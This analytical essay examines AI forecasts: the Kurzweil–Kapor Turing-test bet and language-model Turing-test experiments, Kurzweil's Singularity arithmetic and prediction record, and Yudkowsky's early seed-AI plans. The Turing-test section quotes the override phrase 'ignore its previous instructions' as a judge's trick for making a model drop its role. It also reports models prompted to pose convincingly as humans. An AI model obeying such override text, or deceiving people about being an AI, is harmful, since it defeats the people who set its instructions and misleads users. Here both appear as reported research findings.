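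The rules do not specify how many of the three trials the computer has to pass, and this could decide the bet. If judges could not distinguish a machine from people and ranked the four candidates at random, the machine would pass a single trial about 56 percent of the time. Its chance of passing the test would be 92 percent if one success in three trials is enough, but only 18 percent if it has to pass all three.

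A committee of three will have to fill such gaps. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or appoint someone, and together they choose a neutral third member. The rules' definition of a human excludes anyone who has enhanced their intelligence with machine intelligence, even through an external computer. A strict reading could disqualify many people who now use AI every day, so the committee may also have to relax the definition.

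In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that human conversation depends on having a body, senses and emotions. His best argument was that most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning they never put it into words, so a machine could not learn it by reading. He thought a machine that learned by reading might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam but would not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". He also recalled the 1980s, when investors put money into expert systems that never lived up to their promoters' claims.

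Kurzweil called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling argument. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002), he answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn by dealing with people directly. He added that the test measures behavior, so a machine would need to respond convincingly to emotions, whether or not it felt any.

The bet appears to be still open in December 2026, and there is no sign that anyone has held an official session. Either man may call one before 2029 if he raises the money. Kurzweil has been cautious about claiming victory. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed by the chatbot, posted a transcript and expected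 a long period of dubious claims.

Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, using the bet's terms, and 525 forecasters put the chance at 85 percent. A related Metaculus question, about a long test with informed and adversarial judges, had a median date of May 2029, which implies only a little over a 50 percent chance by the end of that year. Forecasters therefore seem to expect the bet's version to be easier to pass.

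### Turing tests on language models

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. Two years later he said it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass his test. The first prediction was about 25 years too early, but a machine may pass the test before the hundred years are up.

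*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the best-known Turing test experiments on language models, with results first circulated in 2025. In each game, a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a model on a split screen, then chose which was human. The judges, who were students and paid online participants, played 1,023 games. Some models received only basic instructions, while others also received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

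With the persona, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56 percent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa to 38 percent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that Jones and Bergen included to check that judges were paying attention, got 23 percent.

They then repeated the test with a fixed length of 15 minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, got 59 percent, and LLaMa again got 56 percent. Because the model changed, the drop from 73 to 59 percent is weak evidence about the effect of time. LLaMa is a better comparison, and its score among online participants fell from 65 percent in the short test to 56 percent in the long one. This may mean that longer conversations help judges, but with about 150 games in each group, the nine-point difference could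 easily be due to chance.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got a very different result with no time limit. They tested GPT-4-Turbo on judges who were not AI experts, and 36 of 37 identified it correctly, after 14 minutes on average. For comparison, they ran a game Turing described, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges answered correctly.

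They suggest that other models may have passed because of short time limits, but game length had no significant effect on accuracy in their own data. The model and its instructions are at least as likely an explanation. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, and told it to answer in formal language and at most two sentences, which is almost the opposite of the persona that worked for GPT-4.5.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran another test with no time limit, this time on ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected Finnish to be harder for the model than English because there is less Finnish text to learn from. They had the model write its own instructions for playing a human. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were too unsure to count, so the model passed. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person,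 and they were wrong more often than right when they relied on language.

Only 33 judges reached a verdict, and 52 percent of them were right. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 69 percent, so Finnish judges might be able to spot the model two times out of three, far better than guessing.

These experiments count against Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge, though not conclusively. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a model, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. More of what people know from experience can be learned from text than Kapor thought. But Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and the slang right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training,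 so expert judges who ask about their own experience may still have an advantage.

Speech appears to be harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which covers spoken conversations, human judges were about 73 percent accurate. This does not affect the bet, which allows only text.

### How the experiments compare with the bet

| | The bet | Jones and Bergen, longer test | Segersven and Henttonen | Temtsin and colleagues |
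|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | 15 minutes, shared between two candidates | 30 to 100 minutes per game, but only about five questions | No limit, 14 minutes on average |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Paid online participants | Volunteers from a university's participant pool | Non-experts at a university |
| People competing with the machine | Three | One | One | One |
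| Needed to pass | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two people | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than when a man imitates a woman |
| Result | None yet | GPT-5 passed | ChatGPT 5.2 passed | GPT-4-Turbo failed |

The tests differ most in how much a judge can ask. In the 15-minute test, a typical conversation had 22 messages, or about 11 replies from the machine. At the same pace, two hours would allow about 88 replies. If each reply had a 1 percent chance of giving the machine away, it would get through 11 replies undetected 90 percent of the time, but through 88 replies 41 percent. The Finnish games lasted long enough, but participants spent part of that time answering other people's questions, and five questions are very few.

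A judge with two hours could also try methods that most participants did not think of. Jones and Bergen found that the most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, a common trick for making a model drop its role. Developers could train a model to resist these tricks, but a judge could invent others during the interview.

The bet does not require expert judges, although Kapor's seat on the committee lets him argue for them. It's unclear how much expertise would help. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at telling them from humans. But they did not test a group of specialists who had practised for the task, and they recommend testing experts and holding conversations of an hour or more.

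Models passed the standard short test several years before 2029, but no published experiment comes close to meeting the bet's conditions. The bet is open until the end of 2029, and Kurzweil looks more likely to win than Kapor if somebody builds a machine for the purpose and the committee does not require it to pass all three trials.

### Imitation and general intelligence

Many researchers doubt that passing the test would show much about intelligence. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that language models routinely pass casual versions of it, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any strong sense. Fluent text used to be a sign of a thinking person because only people could produce it, but now language models can too.

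The details of the experiments support this objection. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of the five-minute games. More often, they made small talk and judged the candidates' writing style or personality. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who picked the person because he or she did not know something. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two experimenters, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The models did well partly by making the kinds of mistakes a person would, and they needed instructions on how to make them.

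Kurzweil had answered this objection in his 2002 argument for the bet. He wrote that a competent judge can move quickly between subjects and so touch on all human knowledge. No set of tricks, he argued, could get a machine through a properly designed test without full human intelligence. He thought the machine would have to be more intelligent than people, because it has to defend an invented life story while the human candidates can use their own.

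This reply works well against the five-minute test. In two hours, a judge can teach the candidate a new game, return to a story told an hour earlier or ask it to explain a joke. ELIZA would fail at these tasks, and a machine that handled them all would have considerable general ability.

But the reply proves less than Kurzweil claimed, because the machine only has to do as well as the ordinary people it competes with. If a judge asks for a proof in number theory, the machine can say it was never good at maths, as most people would. Under the bet's rules, a judge also has only two hours of typed conversation, which cannot show whether a machine can run a project for six months or notice that its own research has gone wrong.

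A machine can also fail the test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Developers usually train their models to say that they are AI, and judges may recognize a model that can prove theorems as a machine because it answers too quickly or shows too much knowledge. Kurzweil's Turing test forecast could therefore come true in 2029 while his broader AGI forecast fails, or the reverse. The AGI forecast is also open until the end of 2029, but no Turing test result can settle it. That would require evidence that AI can do the full range of human work and, by his 2024 definition, do it better than anyone.

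## Ray Kurzweil's singularity of 2045 and the record of his dated predictions

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He got the later date mainly by calculating how much computing power people will be able to buy. Although 2045 is still nineteen years away, anyone can check that calculation now. Many of his predictions for 2009 and 2019 can also be checked, which gives some idea of how far to trust him.

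### The 2045 calculation

AI Impacts reconstructed the argument from *The Singularity Is Near*. With the multiplication written out, it runs as follows:

1. All human brains together perform about 10^26 cps. This is 10^16 for each brain, times ten billion people.
2. In 2005 people spent more than $100 billion a year on computing. By 2030 they will spend $10^12, or a trillion dollars.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 cps. A trillion dollars is 10^9 times $1,000, so a year's spending will buy 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps, as much as all human brains.
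4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps. A year's spending will then buy 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 cps, a billion times as much as all human brains.

The billion in step 4 is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion dollars, so Kurzweil's underlying prediction is that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy as much computing power as all human brains combined.

This requires going from 10^17 cps in, say, 2032 to 10^26 in 2045, a billionfold gain in thirteen years, or a doubling about every five months. The curve in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, rises more slowly. It gives about 2.4 × 10^24 cps for $1,000 in 2045 and reaches 10^26 only around 2049. On that curve, a trillion dollars spent in 2045 would buy machines with about 24 million times humanity's computing power, and a billion times humanity's computing power would cost about $41 trillion.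 According to the appendix, the world was already devoting about a trillion dollars a year to computing in 2005, roughly ten times the figure in step 2.

Four years is a small discrepancy in a forecast made forty years ahead. The larger problem is that the price of computation has fallen much more slowly than either version requires. At the rate Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 cps until around 2093.

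### Why a billion

Some growth equations do produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose it grows at a rate equal to its square, so that dW/dt = W². Then W = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. Kurzweil considers equations of this type in the appendix but finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He keeps to the curve he used for computing prices, which stays finite. No year on that curve differs in kind from the year before, so he has to choose a level to call the Singularity.

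AI Impacts' main objection is that Kurzweil does not explain why the level should be a billion times humanity's total. He allows that by the early 2030s the world could already be adding as much as 10^29 cps a year, a thousand times that total. The choice of level also affects the date, since the schedule in steps 3 and 4 would put the Singularity around 2036 if a thousandfold were enough and around 2041 if a millionfold were.

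In the book, Kurzweil answers that the early 2030s won't be the Singularity because the new machines won't yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. This restates his choice without explaining it. He comes closer to a reason in his 2005 questions and answers, where he says the Singularity will come when progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow, with machines redesigning themselves in ever shorter cycles. This could plausibly take some years after machines match humanity's computing power, but nothing in his argument implies that it would take a billionfold increase.

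AI Impacts suggests that the number might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. This is probably the most charitable reading, but it would make 2045 the latest likely date rather than the expected one.

AI Impacts also points out that the calculation uses the computing power built in one year rather than the total in existence, which is what matters. This makes little difference, because if production doubles every year, all the earlier years together add about one more year's worth, and the total is at most twice the year's output. The absence of software is more serious, because a billion times the computing power would not make machines a billion times as intelligent if nobody knew how to use it. Kurzweil relies on brain research to supply the software, but he never compares the pace of that research with that of hardware.

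### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024, Kurzweil keeps the date of around 2045 but now describes the Singularity as the merger of people with AI. He predicts that nanotechnology will connect people's brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving them millions of times the computing power they were born with. In the 2005 questions and answers, an "intimate merger" of people and technology was part of the precursor to the Singularity.

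According to a Cato Institute review, self-redesign is the core of Kurzweil's definition of the singularity. People would have access to their own "source code", and a super AI could redesign both itself and them. This keeps some of the older idea of recursive self-improvement but extends the improvement to people.

The predicted increase is also smaller. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes an earlier prediction that merging with AI would multiply people's effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. The new book predicts "many millions-fold", as quoted in The New Republic's *The Prophet*. If ten billion people each had a million times the computing power of a brain, they would need 10^32 cps in total, a thousandth of the 10^35 in the original calculation. The new version therefore requires less computing power, but it also requires engineers to link living brains to computers, which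 is a demanding problem in biology and medicine.

Kurzweil writes that progress has "kept on schedule", but by his own figures it has fallen behind. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. The appendix curve rises about 220,000-fold over the same period, about 20 times as much. Computing power per dollar doubled about every 16 months, compared with every 12 on the curve. If the 16-month pace continued from the curve's 2005 starting point, $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps in the early 2070s.

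Some of his intermediate dates have also moved. In 2005 he expected that in the 2020s, cheap tabletop devices would manufacture almost anything from raw materials by rearranging molecules. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he now expects people to master atom-by-atom construction in the 2030s. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Nautilus reports that the new book puts this at 2030. It is hard to see why the date of the merger should stay the same when he now expects nanotechnology, which the merger depends on, to arrive later.

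### What would count in 2045

The forecast is still open, and parts of it may never be scorable. People will be able to check the billionfold figure only as a claim about hardware, by comparing the computing power built in 2045 with 10^35 cps. Kurzweil gave no test for the "profound and disruptive transformation" he predicted.

The 2024 version is easier to score if it requires a physical connection to the brain, since people will either have such connections by 2045 or not. If using AI through a phone or a pair of glasses also counts, the merger has arguably begun, because people already use these devices to query AI in data centres. The New Republic calls Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". Whether the prediction is judged correct will depend largely on how generously people read his words, and he has read them generously himself.

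### Kurzweil's grades for 2009

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains detailed predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, according to John Rennie's 2010 IEEE Spectrum article *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

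By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent, a figure his admirers often repeat.

Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two. He can fairly claim some credit for these. For example, he predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM planned to start running one in 2012. If critics thought such a machine was decades away, his forecast was still more useful than theirs, even though it was three years too early.

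He applies the same argument to the Turing test. If a machine passes in 2033, he writes, Kapor will win their bet, but Kurzweil's vision of the future will still have been essentially correct. He would presumably say the same about a Singularity in 2050.

### Other people's grades

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found the existing ratings unsatisfactory and organised his own. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divides the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Armstrong looked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future, according to a companion post with the same title. Eighteen people signed up and nine graded statements, each in a different random order, on a five-point scale from true to false. They made 531 assessments, and one volunteer graded every statement.

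A separate group graded the predictions on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points for good works. Their grades were harsher, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. But this group did not grade the predictions in random order, so its result is less reliable.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four people took part, and 24 of them graded every statement. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions alone, using stricter rules. If a prediction joined two claims with "and", both had to be true. Luu found 4 correct out of the 59 that were clear enough to grade.

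| Graders | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Dan Luu, 2022 | 59 for 2019 or earlier | 7% | 93% |

Timing explains little of the difference between Kurzweil's grades and the first panel's. The nine volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011, including most of the predictions Kurzweil calls essentially correct. Armstrong also counted 25 more predictions than Kurzweil did, but that explains little either. Even if all 25 were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would be 74 percent of 172. Most of the disagreement must be about what the predictions meant or what was true at the time.

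Kurzweil predicted, for example, that by 2009 people would use glasses that project images onto the retina. He marked this correct because a few companies made wearable displays and some US Army units used them, and he pointed out that he had not said such displays would be common. Luu marked it wrong because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, and a prediction should not count as a success if it describes limited uses that existed when it was made.

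Kurzweil's reading of that sentence is defensible on its own, but he is not consistent. He had also predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets, and he gave the example of a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He reads this prediction loosely but relies on his exact words for the one about glasses. Rennie, who gave no overall score, made the same complaint about Kurzweil's defences in general.

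Kurzweil was also lenient in grading his prediction that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. He admitted that most text was not dictated, but marked the prediction partially correct because good dictation apps had just appeared.

Luu's 7 percent probably understates how much Kurzweil got right, because a mostly accurate prediction can fail on one detail and a Wikipedia summary may omit qualifications in the book. But Luu also found a problem with Armstrong's percentages, which pool every grade from every volunteer. When Luu instead averaged the 2019 grades for each statement, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true" on the five-point scale. The panels may also have been biased, because the volunteers came largely from online communities with strong views about AI. The panels' 42 percent is still the best available estimate for 2009, since it comes from several people other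 than Kurzweil.

### What the record implies for 2045

Whether a hit rate of 42 percent is impressive depends on how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance, but nobody has calculated the rate expected by chance. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that most local roads would not change. Luu found that Kurzweil's successes were mainly of this kind, including the predictions that the world economy would not collapse and that deaf people would widely use cochlear implants, whose use was already growing steadily.

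Rennie thought some of Kurzweil's most celebrated predictions were not original either. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million home and office terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. In 2005 he told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant only that they would shrink into pocket devices, BlackBerry phones had fit that description since 2002.

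Many of the predictions also assume that computers will keep getting smaller and cheaper, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The 147 predictions are therefore much weaker evidence for or against Kurzweil than 147 independent tests would be.

The volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as less accurate than those for 2009, as one would expect of forecasts made twice as far ahead. He published the 2045 forecast in 2005, forty years ahead. Many of the failed predictions may only be late, and some readers of Armstrong's results suggested that events take twice as long as Kurzweil expects. If that were true of the 2045 forecast, the Singularity would come around 2085. The rule is rough, but this date is close to those implied by the slower fall in computing prices.

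The 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, and marked all five false. All five were about virtual reality or remote communication convincing enough to replace being in the same room. One was that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but is much better at predicting software. Speech recognition and machine translation did become good enough for everyday use by about 2019, though they had seemed far from it in 1999.

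This pattern makes his 2029 date for human-level AI more credible than his 2045 date for the Singularity. Human-level AI depends heavily on software, and AI has advanced very quickly without the brain scanners he expected. The Singularity as he first described it depends on an enormous fall in the price of hardware, and his 2024 version also depends on connecting living brains to computers. AI could speed up both developments, but his past predictions give little reason to expect either on his schedule.

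## The Singularity Institute's plan to build seed AI by 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky originally set 2010 as a deadline for his own project to build seed AI, whereas Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil were predicting what other people would build. Within about a year he was also giving similar dates as predictions, and people still argue about how to judge them.

### How the date moved

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* started from a hardware trend, combined it with a simple model of machines improving their own hardware, and arrived at 2021, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. He later asked what happens if computing speed doubles every two years and AIs running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The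 total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point the speed in this idealised model becomes infinite.

Two other early dates, 2035 and 2025, are less certain. In January 2001, mailing-list correspondent Jim Fehlinger recalled that Yudkowsky had named first 2035 and then 2025. Yudkowsky did not correct him, but Fehlinger may have been thinking of something else. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky mentions 2035 as roughly the year when, according to an old trend line, engineers would be working with single atoms.

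*The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted in October 1999, sets out a "hoped-for timeline" in which the world's computers would donate a day's spare capacity to Yudkowsky's future institute on 8 January 2008. The seed AI would begin rewriting itself at 9 in the morning and take over a small laboratory at 10, and the Singularity would arrive at 2 in the afternoon, leaving "no time to panic".

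Yudkowsky (2000) published the serious version, *The Plan to Singularity*, on 1 January 2000. He set a target date of 2010 and said that 2005 would be better, but he called the target "not the most likely date". His best guess for AI, if progress continued at its current rate, was 2020. In a mailing-list post announcing the plan that day, he added the condition that work start soon.

| When he or the Institute gave it | Date | How they described it |
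|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2021 | A calculation from hardware trends |
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | A hoped-for timeline |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | A target, with AI otherwise expected in 2020 |
| January 2001 | Up to 2020 | The range for the Singularity |
| 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | The Institute's best guess |

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky chose 2010 because he was afraid of nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that can build almost anything atom by atom. He thought armies would rush to turn such machines into weapons, and that the resulting war could kill everyone. He argued that these weapons would lack the built-in limitations that make nuclear war less likely. He believed a superintelligent AI could prevent the war, but only if it arrived first.

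To find out how much time he had, he estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers at 2040. He gave nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 percent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, with a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments. AI therefore had to arrive about ten years earlier than it would without intervention. He considered this feasible because AI was easy to invest in, but he thought copying minds was too far behind to catch up.

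Yudkowsky wrote that an action should be judged by how much it changes the chances of good and bad outcomes. By that standard, a target date can make sense even if the project will probably miss it. A crash programme that raised the chance of AI arriving before nanotechnology from 10 to 20 percent, for example, would still probably fail, but it might be the most valuable thing anyone could do.

He also planned for losing the race. One idea was to design space stations where some people could survive. Another was to design in advance a seed AI that would make up for its lack of intelligence by running on the enormously fast computers nanotechnology would provide. In case of a nuclear war, he wanted to preserve AI research in a form survivors could use decades later.

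Nobody had built the nanotechnology he feared by 2010 or 2020, and nobody has built it since. The forecast, which came with stated odds, clearly failed. A good forecaster's 95 percent ranges should fail only one time in twenty. The failure also removed the main reason for the 2010 deadline, since an AI project that took until 2030 would not have lost the race he described.

### From a programming tool to a mind

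In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought that a mind was too complex for any one project to build on a realistic budget. He wanted to start an industry that would do most of the work, as thousands of companies and volunteers had done for the Web. The industry would have to be useful before it produced anything like a mind, so he proposed AI that would cut the cost of software by helping programmers write and debug code. Information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so the savings could be large. The work would also develop the programming skill that the AI would later need to improve itself.

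In outline, the plan was as follows:

1. Programmers create Flare, a new programming language, and release it free with its source code.
2. Yudkowsky and others write Aicore, a set of general reasoning tools. Companies and volunteers adapt it to particular jobs, such as debugging or analysing cash flow, and share their improvements.
3. Copies of Aicore around the world exchange the useful rules and methods they discover.
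4. Aicore learns to translate freely between Flare, other programming languages and the machine code that processors run. It can then understand and speed up every part of its own program.
5. Researchers use the accumulated tools to build Elisson, a full seed AI, and if necessary rent a supercomputer to run it.

Yudkowsky hoped for a first release of Flare within a year and a version of Aicore that did something impressive within two or three. He did not expect many users in the first four years. That left six years before the deadline for the last three steps, which he did not schedule because he thought dates so far ahead would be unrealistic. He called even the early dates "wild guesses". He estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years.

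His model was Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko used rules of thumb, such as investigating extreme cases, and could apply them to the rules themselves to produce new ones. It did well in fields as different as games and chip design. Most famously, it helped Lenat design fleets of imaginary spaceships that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and expected Aicore to match or exceed it.

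He also considered Eurisko the only serious attempt to design a whole mind. He found this comforting because it meant there was "no long history of failure to contend with". But he reached this conclusion by excluding decades of other AI projects, most of which had promised more than they delivered. Eurisko was not a very encouraging example either. Lenat credited himself with slightly more than half of the first wargame victory, and the program never improved itself enough to work without him. Lenat spent most of his later career on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

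### How the seed AI was to improve itself

In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to invent nanotechnology and build better hardware.

He worked out the design in a long document that he first published in 1998 as *Coding a Transhuman AI* and later retitled *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. Its basic unit is the "domdule", short for domain module, which gives the AI a feel for one subject. A domdule has to do four things. Suppose the subject is computer code, and the AI is examining a part of itself that looks up names in a long list:

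1. It *represents* the code in a form that reflects how the parts fit together.
2. It *notices* simple facts, for instance that the program reads the whole list from the top every time, although the list never changes.
3. It *understands* what the code is for, which is finding a name, so the order of the list does not matter.
4. It *invents* a design that serves the same purpose better, such as an index.

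The change makes the AI faster, so it can examine more of its own code in the same time. Yudkowsky thought that people were bad at programming because the human brain has a visual system but nothing similar for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind person painting a picture one dot at a time. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive a program as directly as people see a scene.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he circulated in draft in April 2002, puts this idea into a broader theory of the mind. It describes five levels, each built from the one below:

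- **Code** is the lowest level, corresponding roughly to the wiring of the brain.
- **Sensory modalities** are systems such as vision that pick out features in raw data. An AI could have one for code.
- **Concepts** are reusable ideas that the mind abstracts from experience, such as "red" or "loop".
- **Thoughts** combine concepts into structures for a particular occasion, much as sentences combine words.
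- **Deliberation** is a series of thoughts directed at a goal, such as explaining something or designing it.

Self-improvement connects the top level of this structure, deliberation, to the bottom level, code. A seed AI could deliberate about its own code and change it to deliberate better, whereas people can deliberate about how their brains work but can't rewire them.

The loop is hard to keep going because an AI that only makes its existing program faster will soon run out of things to speed up. In the terms used earlier for Good's intelligence explosion, its k is below 1. Yudkowsky knew this, and he expected the self-optimising version of Aicore to be full of clever coding tricks but unable to do scientific research. He wrote that a runaway would also need a "fundamental spark of creativity". Adding this spark is the most important step in the design and the one he explained least. The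 Plan says that the developers will do it in the final stage, but not how.

### Why the date came forward

In May 2000, less than five months after publishing the Plan, Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). By September he had marked large parts of the Plan obsolete, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

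The Institute now planned for a private team of researchers to build a seed AI in three stages. Its old plan, to start an industry and develop the AI in public, became a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected. In January Yudkowsky had written that no single project had the resources to build a mind. He now thought a small team could probably do it. The main change since January was in his own theory, which nobody had tested by building anything.

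Yudkowsky (2001) gave his reasons for the earlier date on 17 January 2001, in an e-mail headed "What's in store for 2008?" He began with the design, saying that he had once imagined the whole human race networking its computers to build a seed AI, but had since worked out how to build one himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.

The next reason was that Yudkowsky had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so in half a second the brain can take only about 100 steps in a row. He argued that the brain therefore uses most of its billions of neurons to do in parallel what a fast chip could do as a series of small operations. He pointed out that even a spreadsheet would need massively parallel hardware if each processor ran at 200 steps a second.

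That is a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or about 10 to 13 doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the cut alone brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years, from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010.

The argument may be right about arithmetic, which brains do very wastefully. It is much weaker for tasks such as vision, which require examining a huge number of details. A fast chip can examine them one after another, but it still has to perform all the operations. Moravec already assumed efficient programs running on ordinary processors when he estimated 10^14 operations per second, so there was no obvious waste of this kind left to remove.

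The estimate also left out the computation needed for learning. If the cluster had 100 computers, each performing a billion operations a second (about the speed of a good PC in 2001), it would have performed about 3 × 10^18 operations in a year. The image classifier that Carlsmith used as an example took about 10^19 operations to train, which would have taken the cluster about three years. Yudkowsky expected to write most of the AI's abilities by hand or have the AI write them, which would have avoided the need for this training. But nobody has yet found a way to build a general intelligence like that.

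Yudkowsky also wrote that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science and commercial AI to a lesser extent. The Plan treated the arrival of nanotechnology as a deadline for building seed AI, but nanotechnology could also bring AI closer by providing much faster computers. Nanotechnology did not keep advancing as he expected, so both the deadline and this reason to expect AI sooner turned out to be wrong.

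His last reason was that he was asking a different question. He used to ask how absurd it was to think he would ever collect a state pension, and now he asked when he had to act to get something done before the Singularity. The first depends on the date by which the Singularity will almost certainly have happened, and the second on the earliest date it plausibly could. Someone could give 2035 for the first date and 2008 for the second without changing their beliefs, so part of the shift may not have been a change of forecast.

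### What the Institute built

The Institute started with Flare because it was the easiest and most conventional project in the original plan. The language was based on XML, a format that uses labels to mark each piece of a text or data file. A program can add new labels to an XML file without disturbing the existing ones. Flare programs would be written this way too. A line that calculates a price could include a note that the amount is in dollars, or that somebody suspects a bug, and tools that didn't need the note would ignore it. This would suit an AI that worked by noticing and recording facts about its own code.

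According to the Singularity Institute's project page (2001), Flare would let an AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code" without its builders having to become compiler specialists. Yudkowsky (2001) forwarded the launch announcement on 24 July 2001 and named Dmitriy Myshkin as project leader. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) reported the launch the same day. The team hoped to write its first line of code in late August. By then the Institute already doubted that Flare would be ready in time for the AI and expected to write at least the prototype in Python.

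According to Timelines, the Institute officially cancelled Flare in 2003. Under the January 2000 schedule, Flare should by then have been stable enough for AI development, with a growing community of users. Flare was the easiest part of the plan, and work on the hard parts had hardly begun when it was cancelled.

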